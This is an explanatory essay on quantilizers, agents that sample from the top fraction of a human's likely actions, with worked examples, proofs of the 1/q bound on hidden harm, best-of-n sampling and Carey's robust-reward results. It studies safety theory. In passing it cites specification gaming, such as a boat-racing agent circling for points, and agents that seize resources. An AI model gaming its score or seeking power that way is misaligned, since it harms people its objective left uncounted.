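# Imitation as the limiting case of quantilization, and its bound on expected harm

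## What a quantilizer is, and why imitation is one

A quantilizer is an artificial agent that chooses at random among the better actions a person might take, instead of searching for the best action available. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* in November 2015, and AAAI, a large AI research association, lists it in *AI, Ethics, and Society* among the papers from a 2016 workshop. A number, q, sets how selective the agent is. At one end of q's range, the agent copies the person, and Taylor's main result is simply that the copy does, on average, exactly as much unforeseen harm as the person would have done.

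### The trouble with maximizing

Researchers often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which scores every action by how well things would turn out on average and takes the action with the highest score. But the people who write the scoring rule leave things out. Taylor's abstract gives the example of a maximizer tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. Since a crash doesn't appear in the score, the maximizer will cause one if the most profitable plan involves it. This problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they can search through more plans and so have more strange ones to choose from.

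Small versions of this problem often appear in simulations, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several. A program playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Others gained free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions. These failures were harmless, and the designers could patch the score and try again. Taylor was concerned with systems powerful enough that the first failure might be serious.

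### The terms, on one small example

In an invented example, a trader at an investment fund has one decision to make. There is a 50% chance she puts the money in an index fund, a 30% chance she buys shares she has researched, a 19% chance she borrows to buy more of them, and a 1% chance she floods the market with fake orders to manipulate the price. These four percentages are the *base distribution*, which gives the probability that the reference human (or group of humans) would take each available action in a given situation.

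The fund ranks trades by expected profit, which is $2,000 for the index fund, $5,000 for the researched shares, $8,000 for the borrowing and $50,000 for the fake orders. Expected profit is the *proxy utility* here, the stated score by which an agent ranks its actions. It is a proxy because the fund's owners presumably care about other things too, such as not damaging the market.

The *hidden cost* of an action is the harm that the proxy utility does not count. Suppose the fake orders do $1 million of damage to other people on average, and the other three trades do none. The agent doesn't know these figures, only the profits and the trader's habits. The *expected cost* is the average hidden cost, with each action weighted by its probability. For the trader, it is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000.

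An agent's *density ratio* on an action is the agent's probability of taking that action divided by the base distribution's probability of it. If an agent sends the fake orders 2% of the time and the human sends them 1% of the time, the agent's density ratio on that action is 2.

### The procedure

A q-quantilizer, where q is above 0 and at most 1, ranks the actions by proxy utility. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their probabilities under the base distribution add up to q, and drops the rest. It then divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and uses them to draw one action at random.

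With q = 0.5, the fake orders (1%), the borrowing (19%) and the researched shares (30%) make up exactly the top half. The index fund's chance falls to zero, and the chance of each of the other three doubles. The top half contains three of the four trades because q measures probability, not the number of actions. The same procedure at other values of q gives the following chances.

| Trade | Expected profit | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
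|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | $2,000 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Researched shares | $5,000 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Borrowing to buy more | $8,000 | 19% | 38% | 90% | 0% |
| Fake orders | $50,000 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

In the q = 0.1 column, the cut-off falls partway through the borrowing. The fake orders take up one of the ten percentage points, so only nine of the borrowing's nineteen fit. Dividing by 0.1 gives the fake orders a probability of 10% and the borrowing 90%.

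A quantilizer needs a rule for actions tied at the cut-off. Suppose the researched shares are really two trades with the same expected profit, a bank with a base probability of 20% and a retailer with 10%, and set q to 0.35. The two more profitable trades take up twenty percentage points, which leaves fifteen for the tied pair. The definition in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the remainder in proportion to the base distribution, so the bank gets ten points and the retailer five. Taylor's own paper, as Carey notes, allows any order among tied actions, so the bank might get all fifteen. The proportional split seems more natural, because two actions with equal scores keep the relative odds that the human gave them. Taylor's bound on harm holds under both rules, because neither can raise any action's probability above 1/q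 times its base probability.

### From copying to maximizing

At q = 1, the agent samples from the whole base distribution. The ranking has no effect, so the fund could replace expected profit with any other score and the agent would behave the same way. This is imitation, and an agent whose action probabilities equal the base distribution's in every situation is an *exact imitator*. Carey describes imitation and optimization as the two extreme cases of quantilization. Imitation is therefore quantilization at q = 1, so whatever Taylor proved for every q holds for it too.

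Lowering q makes the score influence the agent's choice. At q = 0.5, the agent chooses from the more profitable half of the trader's choices, and its average profit rises from $4,520 to $7,040. At q = 0.01, it acts as the trader would in the most profitable 1% of cases, which in this example means placing fake orders every time. Lowering q further changes nothing here, since the agent already takes the top trade with certainty. In general, as q approaches 0, a quantilizer settles on the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

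That limit is close to maximizing, except that a quantilizer never takes an action to which its base distribution gives zero probability. Suppose a pattern of a million tiny orders would earn more than all four trades together, but no human trader would ever come up with it. An unrestricted maximizer that could find the pattern would use it. A quantilizer with this trader's base distribution would not, because the pattern's probability is zero, and zero divided by q is still zero, however small q is.

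### Why a human base distribution

The definition works with any base distribution. Taylor's example was a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes sense because human behavior carries information that nobody put into the score. The trader may avoid fake orders because of the law, her conscience, or the colleague at the next desk. The 1% reflects all of these influences, which a profit figure leaves out. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. A badly written score might favor a plan that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. Hardly any human would try this, so a quantilizer with a human base distribution would be unlikely to try it either. The same goes for seizing control of resources, which would help with almost any goal.

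A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, so randomness alone does not make it safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes a result about quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform, meaning every outcome is equally likely. Suppose one set of outcomes contains two copies of another, much as staying alive in Pac-Man leaves more possible futures open than dying does. Then at least twice as many ways of assigning scores to the outcomes make the quantilizer favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller. Maximizers show the same tendency, which the paper connects with seeking power.

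Taylor's proposal also makes precise an older idea, satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. A standard objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer to do the job is a very effective way to get a good-enough result. A quantilizer can avoid this objection, but only if the base distribution makes such delegation rare.

The drawback of copying the human exactly, at q = 1, is that the agent gets only the trader's average results. MIRI describes a quantilizer with a human base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, potentially more useful than "a digitized human", because the score steers it toward good outcomes while the base distribution keeps it near familiar behavior. Such an agent can routinely produce ideas that a person has only one day in a hundred.

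How much this buys is open to dispute. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, sketches a way to build one: train a language model on human writing, then prompt it for a good person's account of how they would carry out the task. A single sample is imitation, and makes the system no more powerful than a random good person. Such a system is really unlikely to take over the world, and about as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. To get more out of it, draw many samples and return the one with the best score. (The best of ten samples is not quite a 0.1-quantilizer, but the same cap applies. An action can't win unless it turns up among the ten draws, and the chance of that is at most ten times its base probability.)

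Jermyn doubts that the trade is worth making, because filtering takes away in safety whatever it adds in power and requires a lot of computation. Picking the best of a thousand samples takes a thousand times as much computation as drawing one, yet amounts to only about ten rounds of picking the better half. A commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, and should be compared with systems that are not generative models. That seems a fair reading of Taylor, who started from the maximizer, but it doesn't answer the objection about computation. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

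### The bound, and what it is relative to

Under Taylor's bound, a q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human's, provided that no action has a benefit the score misses. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the human exactly, and its expected harm equals the human's.

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the human's, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof uses the cap on density ratios. The bound is attractive because the designers can use it without listing the harms they forgot, estimating their size, or even suspecting that they exist. An unrestricted maximizer has no comparable bound, because it can put all its weight on an action that the human would never take, and the human's record is then no guide to the harm.

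The bound only compares the agent with the human, so it is reassuring only to the extent that the human is safe. If a trader who sends fake orders on three mornings out of ten replaces the careful one, the expected cost is $300,000 for both the human and a perfect imitator, and the theorem still holds. The bound also covers only the average cost, so even the careful trader's imitator sends fake orders on one morning in a hundred. Jermyn describes a similar problem with the language model, where a prompt asking for a good person may produce someone who merely thinks they are good.

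MIRI acknowledged in the announcement that the approach "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution". This dependence grows as q falls, because a q-quantilizer can multiply the human's risk by up to 1/q. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance. If the person's chance is one in twenty, the quantilizer's could be as high as one in two.

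## One decision among five plans: the bound proved and computed

In this invented example, a factory owner wants to cut spending, and an adviser recommends one of five plans, A to E. A plan's proxy utility is the money it saves the owner. Its hidden cost is the damage it does to other people, which the owner never measures. Both are in thousands of dollars. Plan A is to buy cheaper light bulbs, and plan E is to dump the factory's waste in the river.

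| Plan | Adviser's probability | Proxy utility | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.09 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 0.01 | 50 | 100 |

The expected harm from the adviser's recommendations is 1.38. Plan C contributes 0.20 of this, plan D 0.18 and plan E 1.00, so nearly three quarters of the total comes from plan E, which she recommends one time in a hundred.

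Now the owner replaces her with a quantilizer that uses her probabilities as its base distribution. The bound in the table below is 1.38 divided by q.

| q | Chances of A, B, C, D, E | Proxy utility | Expected cost | Bound | Proxy utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 9%, 1% | 2.55 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 0, 50%, 33.3%, 15%, 1.7% | 3.58 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0, 40%, 40%, 18%, 2% | 3.90 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 1.14 |
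| 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 90%, 10% | 9.50 | 11.80 | 13.80 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100% | 50.00 | 100.00 | 138.00 | −50.00 |

At q = 0.5, the expected cost is exactly twice the adviser's, because all three harmful plans fall inside the top half and each becomes twice as likely. Their added probability comes from dropping plan A, which is harmless. At q = 0.1, plan C, which contributes 0.20 to the adviser's expected cost, drops out. Multiplying the remaining 1.18 by ten gives 11.8, a little under the bound of 13.8. At q = 0.01, only plan E is left.

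The owner ought to care about the last column, but can't compute it. Imitation does better there than quantilization at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. It does slightly worse than quantilization at 0.6, which drops only the light bulbs and is the best value of q for this example. Below a q of about 0.215, the agent does more harm than good. Meanwhile the proxy utility, which the owner can see, rises all the way down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, warns that a designer can keep adjusting a setting for what looks like better performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden.

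### The proof

Write b(a) for the adviser's probability of taking action a, P(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the action's hidden cost.

1. For every action, P(a) ≤ b(a)/q. An action above the cut-off has a probability of exactly b(a)/q, and an action below it has zero. An action at the cut-off gets whatever room remains, which is never more than its full share. At q = 0.5, for example, plan B is at the cut-off, and its chance is 40% against a cap of 60%.
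2. Multiply both sides by c(a). Since the cost is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction, and P(a)c(a) ≤ b(a)c(a)/q.
3. Add up over all the actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side becomes the adviser's expected cost divided by q.

In symbols, Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a)c(a).

The proxy utility only determines which actions lie above the cut-off here. The owner could rank the plans by savings, alphabetically, or by a score that an enemy wrote, and a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm would still be at most ten times the adviser's.

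The same three steps work for any quantity that is never negative. *Embedded Agency* applies them to the amount by which the proxy overestimates an action's true value. If that error averages at most c under a trusted distribution, then it averages at most c/f among the top fraction f. In the worst case, all of the overestimation falls in the fraction the agent keeps. A designer can also choose an acceptable level of risk and solve for f.

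Suppose the owner will tolerate an expected cost of 5. Dividing the adviser's average cost, 1.38, by 5 gives a q of 0.276, and the actual expected cost at that setting is about 4.9. But this calculation depends on a good estimate of the average. An auditor who checks the damage from fifty of the adviser's decisions has about a 60% chance of never seeing plan E. If she doesn't see it, she would put the average near 0.38 and recommend a q of about 0.077, and the expected cost would be nearly 15. *Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of how to estimate the error or find a distribution worth trusting. The bound as a ratio needs no such estimate, but a designer who wants an absolute figure has to account for the rare disasters in the human's record, which are the hardest part of it to measure.

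### What becomes of the bound at q = 1

At q = 1, the first step of the proof becomes P(a) ≤ b(a) for every action. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if the agent's probability were lower than the adviser's for one action, it would have to be higher for another, which would violate the inequality. So P(a) = b(a) for every action, and the agent's expected cost equals the adviser's for every cost function, including those with negative costs.

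The exact imitator matches the adviser's whole distribution of harm, including her 70% chance of doing none and her 1% chance of doing 100 or more. This is a much stronger result than matching her average. An agent that chose plan A 98.62% of the time and plan E 1.38% of the time would also have an expected harm of 1.38, but it would poison the river more often than she does.

The imitator and the adviser have the same odds of choosing each plan, but they won't necessarily make the same choice on a given morning. The imitator may well draw plan E on a day when the adviser would have bought light bulbs.

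### Harms that either happen or don't

Often the worry is about a single event, such as a bankruptcy or a death, and people disagree about how large a cost to assign it. The bound applies without settling this disagreement if we let c(a) be the probability that the event follows from action a. This probability is never negative, so it qualifies as a cost, and its average is the overall probability of the event. An event that has probability p when the human decides therefore has probability at most p/q when the quantilizer decides.

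Suppose plan E has a 50% chance of closing the town's water supply, and the other plans have no chance of closing it. The adviser recommends plan E 1% of the time, so her chance of causing a closure is 0.5%. A 0.1-quantilizer recommends plan E 10% of the time, so its chance is 5%, ten times hers.

The bound tells us nothing about harms that are common enough. The adviser does some damage 30% of the time (with plans C, D and E), so at q = 0.2 the formula gives a limit of 150%, which is no limit on a probability. Whenever q is smaller than p, the adviser's own probability of causing the harm, the quantilizer might cause it every time.

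### The converse, and why nothing scores higher

Taylor proved the converse of the bound: any rule that satisfies it for every non-negative cost function must have a density ratio of at most 1/q on every action. So no rule with the same guarantee can achieve a better score.

Suppose a rule's probability of some action a exceeds the cap, b(a)/q. Let that action cost 1/b(a) and every other action cost zero. The human's expected cost is then 1. The rule's expected cost is its probability of the action divided by b(a), which is more than 1/q, so the rule violates the bound for this cost function. For instance, a rule that recommends plan E 12% of the time has a density ratio of 12 on that plan. If plan E costs 100 and the other plans cost nothing, the adviser's expected cost is 1 and the rule's is 12, so the rule does not guarantee expected harm within ten times the human's.

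Actions that the human would never take need separate treatment, because 1/b(a) is then undefined. If only such an action is harmful, the human's expected harm is zero. A rule that might take the action has positive expected harm, however small, and this exceeds any multiple of the human's. Carey states that a strategy that gives any probability to such an action has no lower limit on how badly it may perform.

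At q = 1, the converse means that the exact imitator is the only agent whose expected cost never exceeds the human's, whatever the costs are. An agent that always recommends plan A, the adviser's favorite, may look more cautious, but it isn't an imitator in the theorem's sense. Its density ratio on plan A is 1/0.40, or 2.5. It does no harm with the costs in the table, but if the cheap light bulbs contained mercury and everything else was harmless, its expected harm would be 2.5 times the adviser's.

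Carey draws a related conclusion about algorithms that choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of a goal score and an imitation score. When the possible actions form a continuum, each one has probability zero under the base distribution, so any method that picks a single action loses the guarantee, no matter how heavily it weights imitation.

Among rules that keep P(a) ≤ b(a)/q, a q-quantilizer gets the most proxy utility. It gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. If a rule leaves room under the cap of a better action while giving probability to a worse one, moving some of that probability to the better action raises its score. When no such move remains, the rule is a q-quantilizer. MIRI likewise describes quantilization as optimal among the strategies that satisfy this cap.

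To see what this is worth, suppose the owner tosses a biased coin instead. Ten times out of eleven, an imitator of the adviser decides, and otherwise the owner takes plan E. This rule also recommends plan E 10% of the time, so it meets the same cap of ten. Its proxy utility is 6.86, well short of the 0.1-quantilizer's 9.5. (Its expected cost also happens to be lower, at about 10.3 against 11.8. But the owner doesn't know the costs, and the two rules carry the same guarantee.)

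Sriraman and Block (2026) arrived at the same rule while studying how to choose among a language model's candidate answers. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, they let the density ratio exceed a limit M but subtract a penalty for the excess, with a weight equal to the highest possible proxy score. The best policy then keeps the ratio within M. It samples from the reference model's top 1/M of answers, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With a smaller penalty, the best policy can be more complicated. The hard cap in Taylor's set-up is therefore not arbitrary, since a heavy enough penalty on the excess leads to the same rule.

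None of this settles which q to use, but Carey's restatement of Taylor's guarantee as a floor on performance helps. If the human's expected hidden cost is at most k, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its proxy utility minus k/q. With k = 1.38, the floor in the factory example is 1.17 at q = 1, rises to 1.28 at q = 0.6, and drops to −4.3 by q = 0.1.

If k were above 1.55, imitation would have the highest floor. The adviser's average proxy utility is 2.55, so the floor for imitating her would then be below 1, the amount plan A saves. Dropping plan A and shifting its probability to the other plans would lower the floor further. Whether imitation is the best choice or just the safest therefore depends on how much unseen harm the adviser already does.

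### A sharper bound from the human's worst decisions

At q = 0.01, the simple bound is 138, although no plan has a cost above 100. A better bound, which uses more information about the human, is the average cost of her worst fraction q of decisions. People in finance call this average *conditional value at risk* or *expected shortfall*. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk in automatic control, describes it as the expected loss in a given fraction of the worst cases.

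The adviser's worst tenth consists of all of plan E (0.01) and all of plan D (0.09). Their average cost is (0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 2)/0.1 = 11.8. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is also 11.8, so the sharper bound is exact here.

The most harmful agent whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q would give the most harmful action as much probability as the cap allows, then move to the next most harmful, until its probabilities add up to 1. This is a quantilizer that ranks actions by harm, and its expected harm is the average over the human's worst fraction q. No other agent under the same cap can have higher expected harm, so this average is an upper bound. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves that the maximum equals this average for a finite number of possibilities, in a setting where an adversary distorts a model's probabilities by at most a fixed factor. *Tractable Relaxations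 of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) uses a more general version and calls it standard.

The two costs agree at every q in the example because the plans that save the most money also do the most damage. Suppose dumping the waste saved nothing, so that plan E ranked last. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose plan D 90% of the time and plan C 10% of the time, at an expected cost of 1.9. At q = 0.5, the expected cost would be 0.76, which is below the adviser's. Quantilizing can therefore make an agent safer than the person it learned from when the score ranks the harmful actions low. Both bounds limit the expected cost when the score doesn't rank those actions low.

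How much the sharper bound helps depends on how the human's harm is spread across plans. Compare the adviser with a colleague whose every plan does 1.38 of harm. Their expected harm is the same, so the simple bound is too. But the colleague's worst tenth is no worse than the rest, so a quantilizer based on his decisions would have an expected harm of 1.38 at any q. With the adviser, selection can concentrate on the one terrible plan. Average harm is therefore not enough to decide which of two people to copy if the copy will be at all selective.

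When costs are discrete, the cut-off for the worst fifth of the adviser's decisions can fall partway through one plan's probability. The average should then count only the part inside the worst fifth, just as a quantilizer does. Here that fifth consists of plan E, plan D and half of plan C's probability, and its average cost is 6.4. Averaging over every plan at least as costly as plan C would include all of plan C and give 4.6, which is not a bound, because a 0.2-quantilizer has an expected cost of 6.4. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the definitions in use and found that most agree for continuous losses but can differ when losses jump. The standard treatment of such cases is *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, by Rockafellar and Uryasev.

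When q is 1, the worst fraction is the whole distribution, so the sharper bound equals the ordinary average, 1.38. At smaller values of q, using the sharper bound requires knowing how the hidden harm is distributed, at least among the worst decisions, which is hard to know. The simple bound is looser, but it requires only the average harm, and not even that when the bound is stated as a ratio.

### Drawing n samples and keeping one

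A quantilizer has to find the cut-off for its top fraction, which is hard when the possible actions are, say, all the paragraphs a person might write. Drawing n samples from an imitator and keeping one is easier. This method has its own bound, with a shorter proof.

Let c₁ to cₙ be the hidden harms of the n samples. None is negative, so the harm of whichever sample the agent keeps is at most their sum. Each sample's expected harm equals the human's, so the expected sum is n times that figure. The expected harm of the kept sample is therefore at most n times the human's. When n = 1, the agent has only one sample to keep, so it is an imitator again.

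The agent may use any rule to choose which sample to keep, including one that selects for harm. For the factory, keeping the one with the highest savings out of ten samples gives the following chances.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw (imitation) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Best of ten | 0.01% | 2.8% | 32.0% | 55.6% | 9.6% |

The expected harm is about 11.0, against a bound of 13.8. The proxy utility is 8.58, necessarily less than the 0.1-quantilizer's 9.5 because both methods have the same cap of ten.

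The exact ratios are often well below n. An action with base probability p turns up at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so its density ratio can't exceed that probability divided by p. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the logarithm of this expression to bound how far best-of-n selection moves a language model from its original distribution. With ten draws, the limit is 9.56 for plan E but only about 2.5 for plan A. Rare actions come closest to the full factor of n, and the human's record contains the least evidence about them.

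The proof requires a fixed number of draws. If the agent keeps drawing until it finds a plan that saves at least 50, it will always end with plan E, after a hundred draws on average. A bound still holds, but the average number of draws replaces n, so the multiplier is a hundred.

Best-of-n selection therefore gives a looser guarantee as computation increases. The best of a thousand samples is almost certain to be plan E, with an expected harm of almost exactly 100. Sriraman and Block propose fixing this by drawing N samples and returning one at random from the best N/M (rounded up). With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the agent picks at random from the best hundred.

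The argument about sums also bounds the expected harm of this method. The expected harm of a random pick from the hundred kept samples is their average harm, which is at most the sum over all thousand samples divided by a hundred. On average, that is ten times the human's expected harm. In the factory, the method's expected harm is about 11.8. Drawing more samples now brings the agent closer to an exact 0.1-quantilizer rather than to a maximizer.

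Sriraman and Block nevertheless expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where designers can tune the number of samples. They prove that, with good tuning, it comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable win rate. The win rate is how often an answer has higher true quality than a fresh draw from the reference model. This is a reasonable measure for a chatbot, but it ignores how much worse a losing answer is. If plan E is already the worst plan, the win rate is the same whether it does a hundred or a million in damage. They also point out that rare outputs with extreme values, which make best-of-n look bad on expected reward, hardly affect win rates. For a designer worried about rare disasters, the cap on the density ratio seems more relevant.

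### The four conditions behind the proof

The first condition is that hidden costs are never negative. Without it, multiplying by the cost could reverse the inequality, and the best-of-n argument would fail because a single cost can exceed a sum that includes negative costs. Many actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs, and a selective agent may keep the harm but lose the benefit that had offset it.

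The proof also uses the same c(a) on both sides, which assumes that an action does the same expected harm whoever takes it. This can fail if the person knows something that the agent does not. For example, the adviser might recommend plan E only when the river is already dry. An agent that recommended it equally often, but on random days, would match her probabilities and do far more damage.

The bound assumes a single decision. A sequence of decisions counts as one if the agent ranks and samples whole sequences. If it ranks and samples each decision separately, the factors of 1/q can multiply, as they may for a program that trades shares every minute.

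Finally, the agent in this example knows the base distribution. Real systems learn it from records of what people did, and may give too much probability to an action that people almost never take, or too little to one they rely on.

An exact imitator doesn't need the first of these conditions, because its expected harm equals the human's even if some of the harms are negative. It still needs the same circumstances as the human and the right probabilities. Over many decisions, it also has to match how the human's later choices depend on what has already happened.

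## When actions may have hidden benefits: Carey's theorems and three simulated tasks

Taylor's bound can fail when some actions have hidden benefits. Suppose a planner is equally likely to route a new road north or south of a town. The northern route will do 1,000 units of damage and the southern route will prevent 999, but the town's score leaves out both effects. If prevented damage counts as negative, the planner's expected hidden damage is half of 1,000 minus half of 999, or 0.5.

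Suppose a 0.5-quantilizer now chooses the route, with construction savings as its proxy utility. If the northern route is slightly cheaper to build, it fills the top half exactly, so the quantilizer chooses it every time and the expected harm is 1,000. The bound would have been 0.5/0.5 = 1. An exact imitator still picks each route half the time, so its expected harm remains 0.5.

The proof fails at its second step because multiplying both sides by −999 reverses the inequality. The planner's low average came from a benefit that the quantilizer discarded.

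### Butterfly effects

MIRI acknowledged this weakness when it announced Taylor's paper, saying that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor was worried about butterfly effects. A woman who leaves home five minutes late may miss a conversation that would have led, decades later, to a vaccine or a war. Nobody can tell which, so people treat the delay as harmless. But perhaps most ordinary actions are very good or very bad in the long run, and a superintelligent system could predict which. The small net expected harm of human actions would then be the difference between a very large expected harm and a very large expected benefit, and a quantilizer might keep most of the harm without the benefit that offset it.

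The severity of this problem depends on the score. If construction savings are unrelated to the hidden damage, the cheaper route is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and the quantilizer's cost averages 0.5 over the two possibilities. A simple score is presumably unrelated to events decades away. The danger seems greater for an agent that ranks actions by predicting their distant consequences, because its ranking can favor actions whose distant effects are extreme.

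Counting only harms saves the theorem. Taylor at one point suggested defining an action's cost as how much worse it is than doing nothing, or zero if it is better. If building no road has a hidden cost of zero, the planner's expected harm is 500 and the quantilizer's is 1,000, which is exactly the bound. But a bound of 1,000 is far above the expected cost of 0.5 that the town was relying on.

### The robust reward problem

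Carey asked when quantilizing is the best response to a flawed score, and when copying or maximizing would be better. In his *robust reward problem*, an action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The explicit reward is the proxy utility, and the implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, so a hidden benefit is a positive implicit reward. The agent also has human demonstrations, which supply the base distribution.

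If the implicit reward could be anything, no agent could guarantee anything. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are *k-adequate*, meaning that the human's expected hidden cost is at most k. A good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should then demonstrate it, as when a driving instructor who never mentions cyclists still avoids hitting them.

An agent's guarantee is its expected true performance in the worst case that fits this assumption. We can picture an adversary who sees the agent's probabilities and then assigns hidden costs and benefits to the actions, constrained only by the human's average and any limits the designer assumes.

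Taylor had described a similar game in January 2016. The agent has an estimate of each action's value, and an adversary chooses the true values, subject to the limit that the size of the error averages at most k under the base distribution. The agent's best response is a quantilizer for some q, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result.

In Carey's game, a hidden benefit on one action allows additional harm on another, whereas in Taylor's, underestimating an action uses up the error allowance just as overestimating does, so the adversary never uses any of it on benefits. The two routes around the town have an average error of 999.5 by Taylor's measure, yet they satisfy Carey's condition with a k of only 0.5.

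### What each agent can guarantee

Write G for the largest hidden benefit that any action could have, and H for the largest hidden harm. Carey's results cover three situations.

| What the designer can assume | Agent with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are at most G, harms have no limit | Quantilizer with a suitable q, possibly 1 | Its proxy utility − k/q − (1 − q)G/q |
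| Harms are at most H, benefits have no limit | Maximizer or exact imitator, whichever figure is higher | Highest proxy utility − H, or the human's average proxy utility − k |
| Neither has a limit | Exact imitator | The human's average proxy utility − k |

The formula for limited benefits follows from the original bound. Adding G to every action's hidden cost ensures that none is negative. The human's average is then at most k + G, so the quantilizer's is at most (k + G)/q. Subtracting G gives a bound of k/q + (1 − q)G/q on the quantilizer's original average. For the two routes, k is 0.5, G is 999 and q is 0.5, so the bound is 1 + 999 = 1,000, which equals the hidden cost the quantilizer actually incurred.

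That match occurs because the two routes are the adversary's best strategy. To hurt an agent most, the adversary gives the full benefit G to every action except the one with the highest density ratio, and gives that action as much harm as the human's average then allows. No other rule with the same maximum density ratio has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. When G is zero, the extra term vanishes, leaving Taylor's original guarantee.

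When harms have a limit and benefits don't, quantilizing loses its advantage. The adversary can put the full harm H on every action the quantilizer keeps, and offset those harms in the human's average with a huge benefit on an action it drops. The quantilizer then does as much harm as a maximizer could, but with a lower score. In the earlier factory example, if the owner knew that no plan could do more than 40 of damage, choosing plan E every time would guarantee 50 − 40 = 10. A 0.5-quantilizer would guarantee 3.9 − 40 = −36.1, and imitating the adviser would guarantee 1.17.

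(Carey's optimality theorem for this situation contains a slip. As printed, it puts a ceiling on every agent's guarantee at both of the figures in the table's second row, yet a maximizer in the factory guarantees 10, well above imitation's 1.17. The proof establishes only that no agent's guarantee exceeds a weighted average of the two, and therefore that none exceeds the larger.)

### With no limits, only exact imitation works

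When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, Carey proves that every agent except the exact imitator can do arbitrarily badly.

Suppose an agent's probabilities differ from the human's. Both sets add up to 1, so the agent must take some action more often than the human does and another action less often. Call these actions "more" and "less", and pick any positive number x.

1. Give "more" a hidden cost of x divided by the human's probability of taking it.
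2. Give "less" a hidden benefit of x divided by the human's probability of taking that one. Every other action has a hidden cost of zero.
3. The human's expected cost is x − x, which is zero, so the demonstrations are k-adequate for any k.
4. The agent's expected cost is x times the difference between its density ratios on the two actions. The ratio on "more" is above 1 and the ratio on "less" is below 1, so the difference is positive, and the cost grows without limit as x does.

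If the human never takes "more", a large enough cost on that action alone will do, as it did with non-negative costs.

This result is stronger than the one for non-negative costs, where a 0.1-quantilizer is still guaranteed to cause at most ten times the human's expected harm. With unlimited benefits, no agent except the exact imitator is guaranteed to stay within even a million times the human's expected harm.

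Very small imitation errors therefore matter. Suppose a learned imitator of the planner chooses the northern route 50.1% of the time instead of 50%. If costs could never be negative, the imitator's largest density ratio relative to the planner, 1.002, would limit the increase in expected cost to 0.2%. But if the northern route costs 1,000 and the other costs −999, the imitator's expected cost is about 2.5, five times the planner's. With larger stakes, the same error could raise the expected cost by any amount.

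The loss is easier to control if hidden effects have limits in both directions. The extra cost of an imperfect imitator is then at most the total probability it has moved from some actions to others, multiplied by the gap between the largest possible cost and the largest possible benefit. Here the imitator has moved 0.1 percentage points and the gap is 1,999, so the extra cost is at most 2, and the actual figure is almost exactly that. A designer who knows these limits can work out how accurate the imitation needs to be. Without them, the guarantee covers only an exact imitator, which no one knows how to build from a finite record of behavior.

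Whether hidden benefits have an upper limit depends on the task. The hidden benefits of sorting invoices are probably small, and someone who knows the business could roughly estimate them. It's hard to see how anyone could do the same for a system that advises governments or designs medicines. Carey concludes that quantilization gives useful theoretical guarantees only when the implicit reward has an upper limit, so the guarantees don't cover much of the work people would most want a powerful system to do.

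### When a q below 1 is worth its price

Even if no action has a hidden benefit, a quantilizer has to gain enough proxy utility to offset the harm it may add. Carey's formula implies that lowering q raises the guarantee as long as the action at the cut-off, even with its largest possible hidden benefit, is worth less than the current guarantee.

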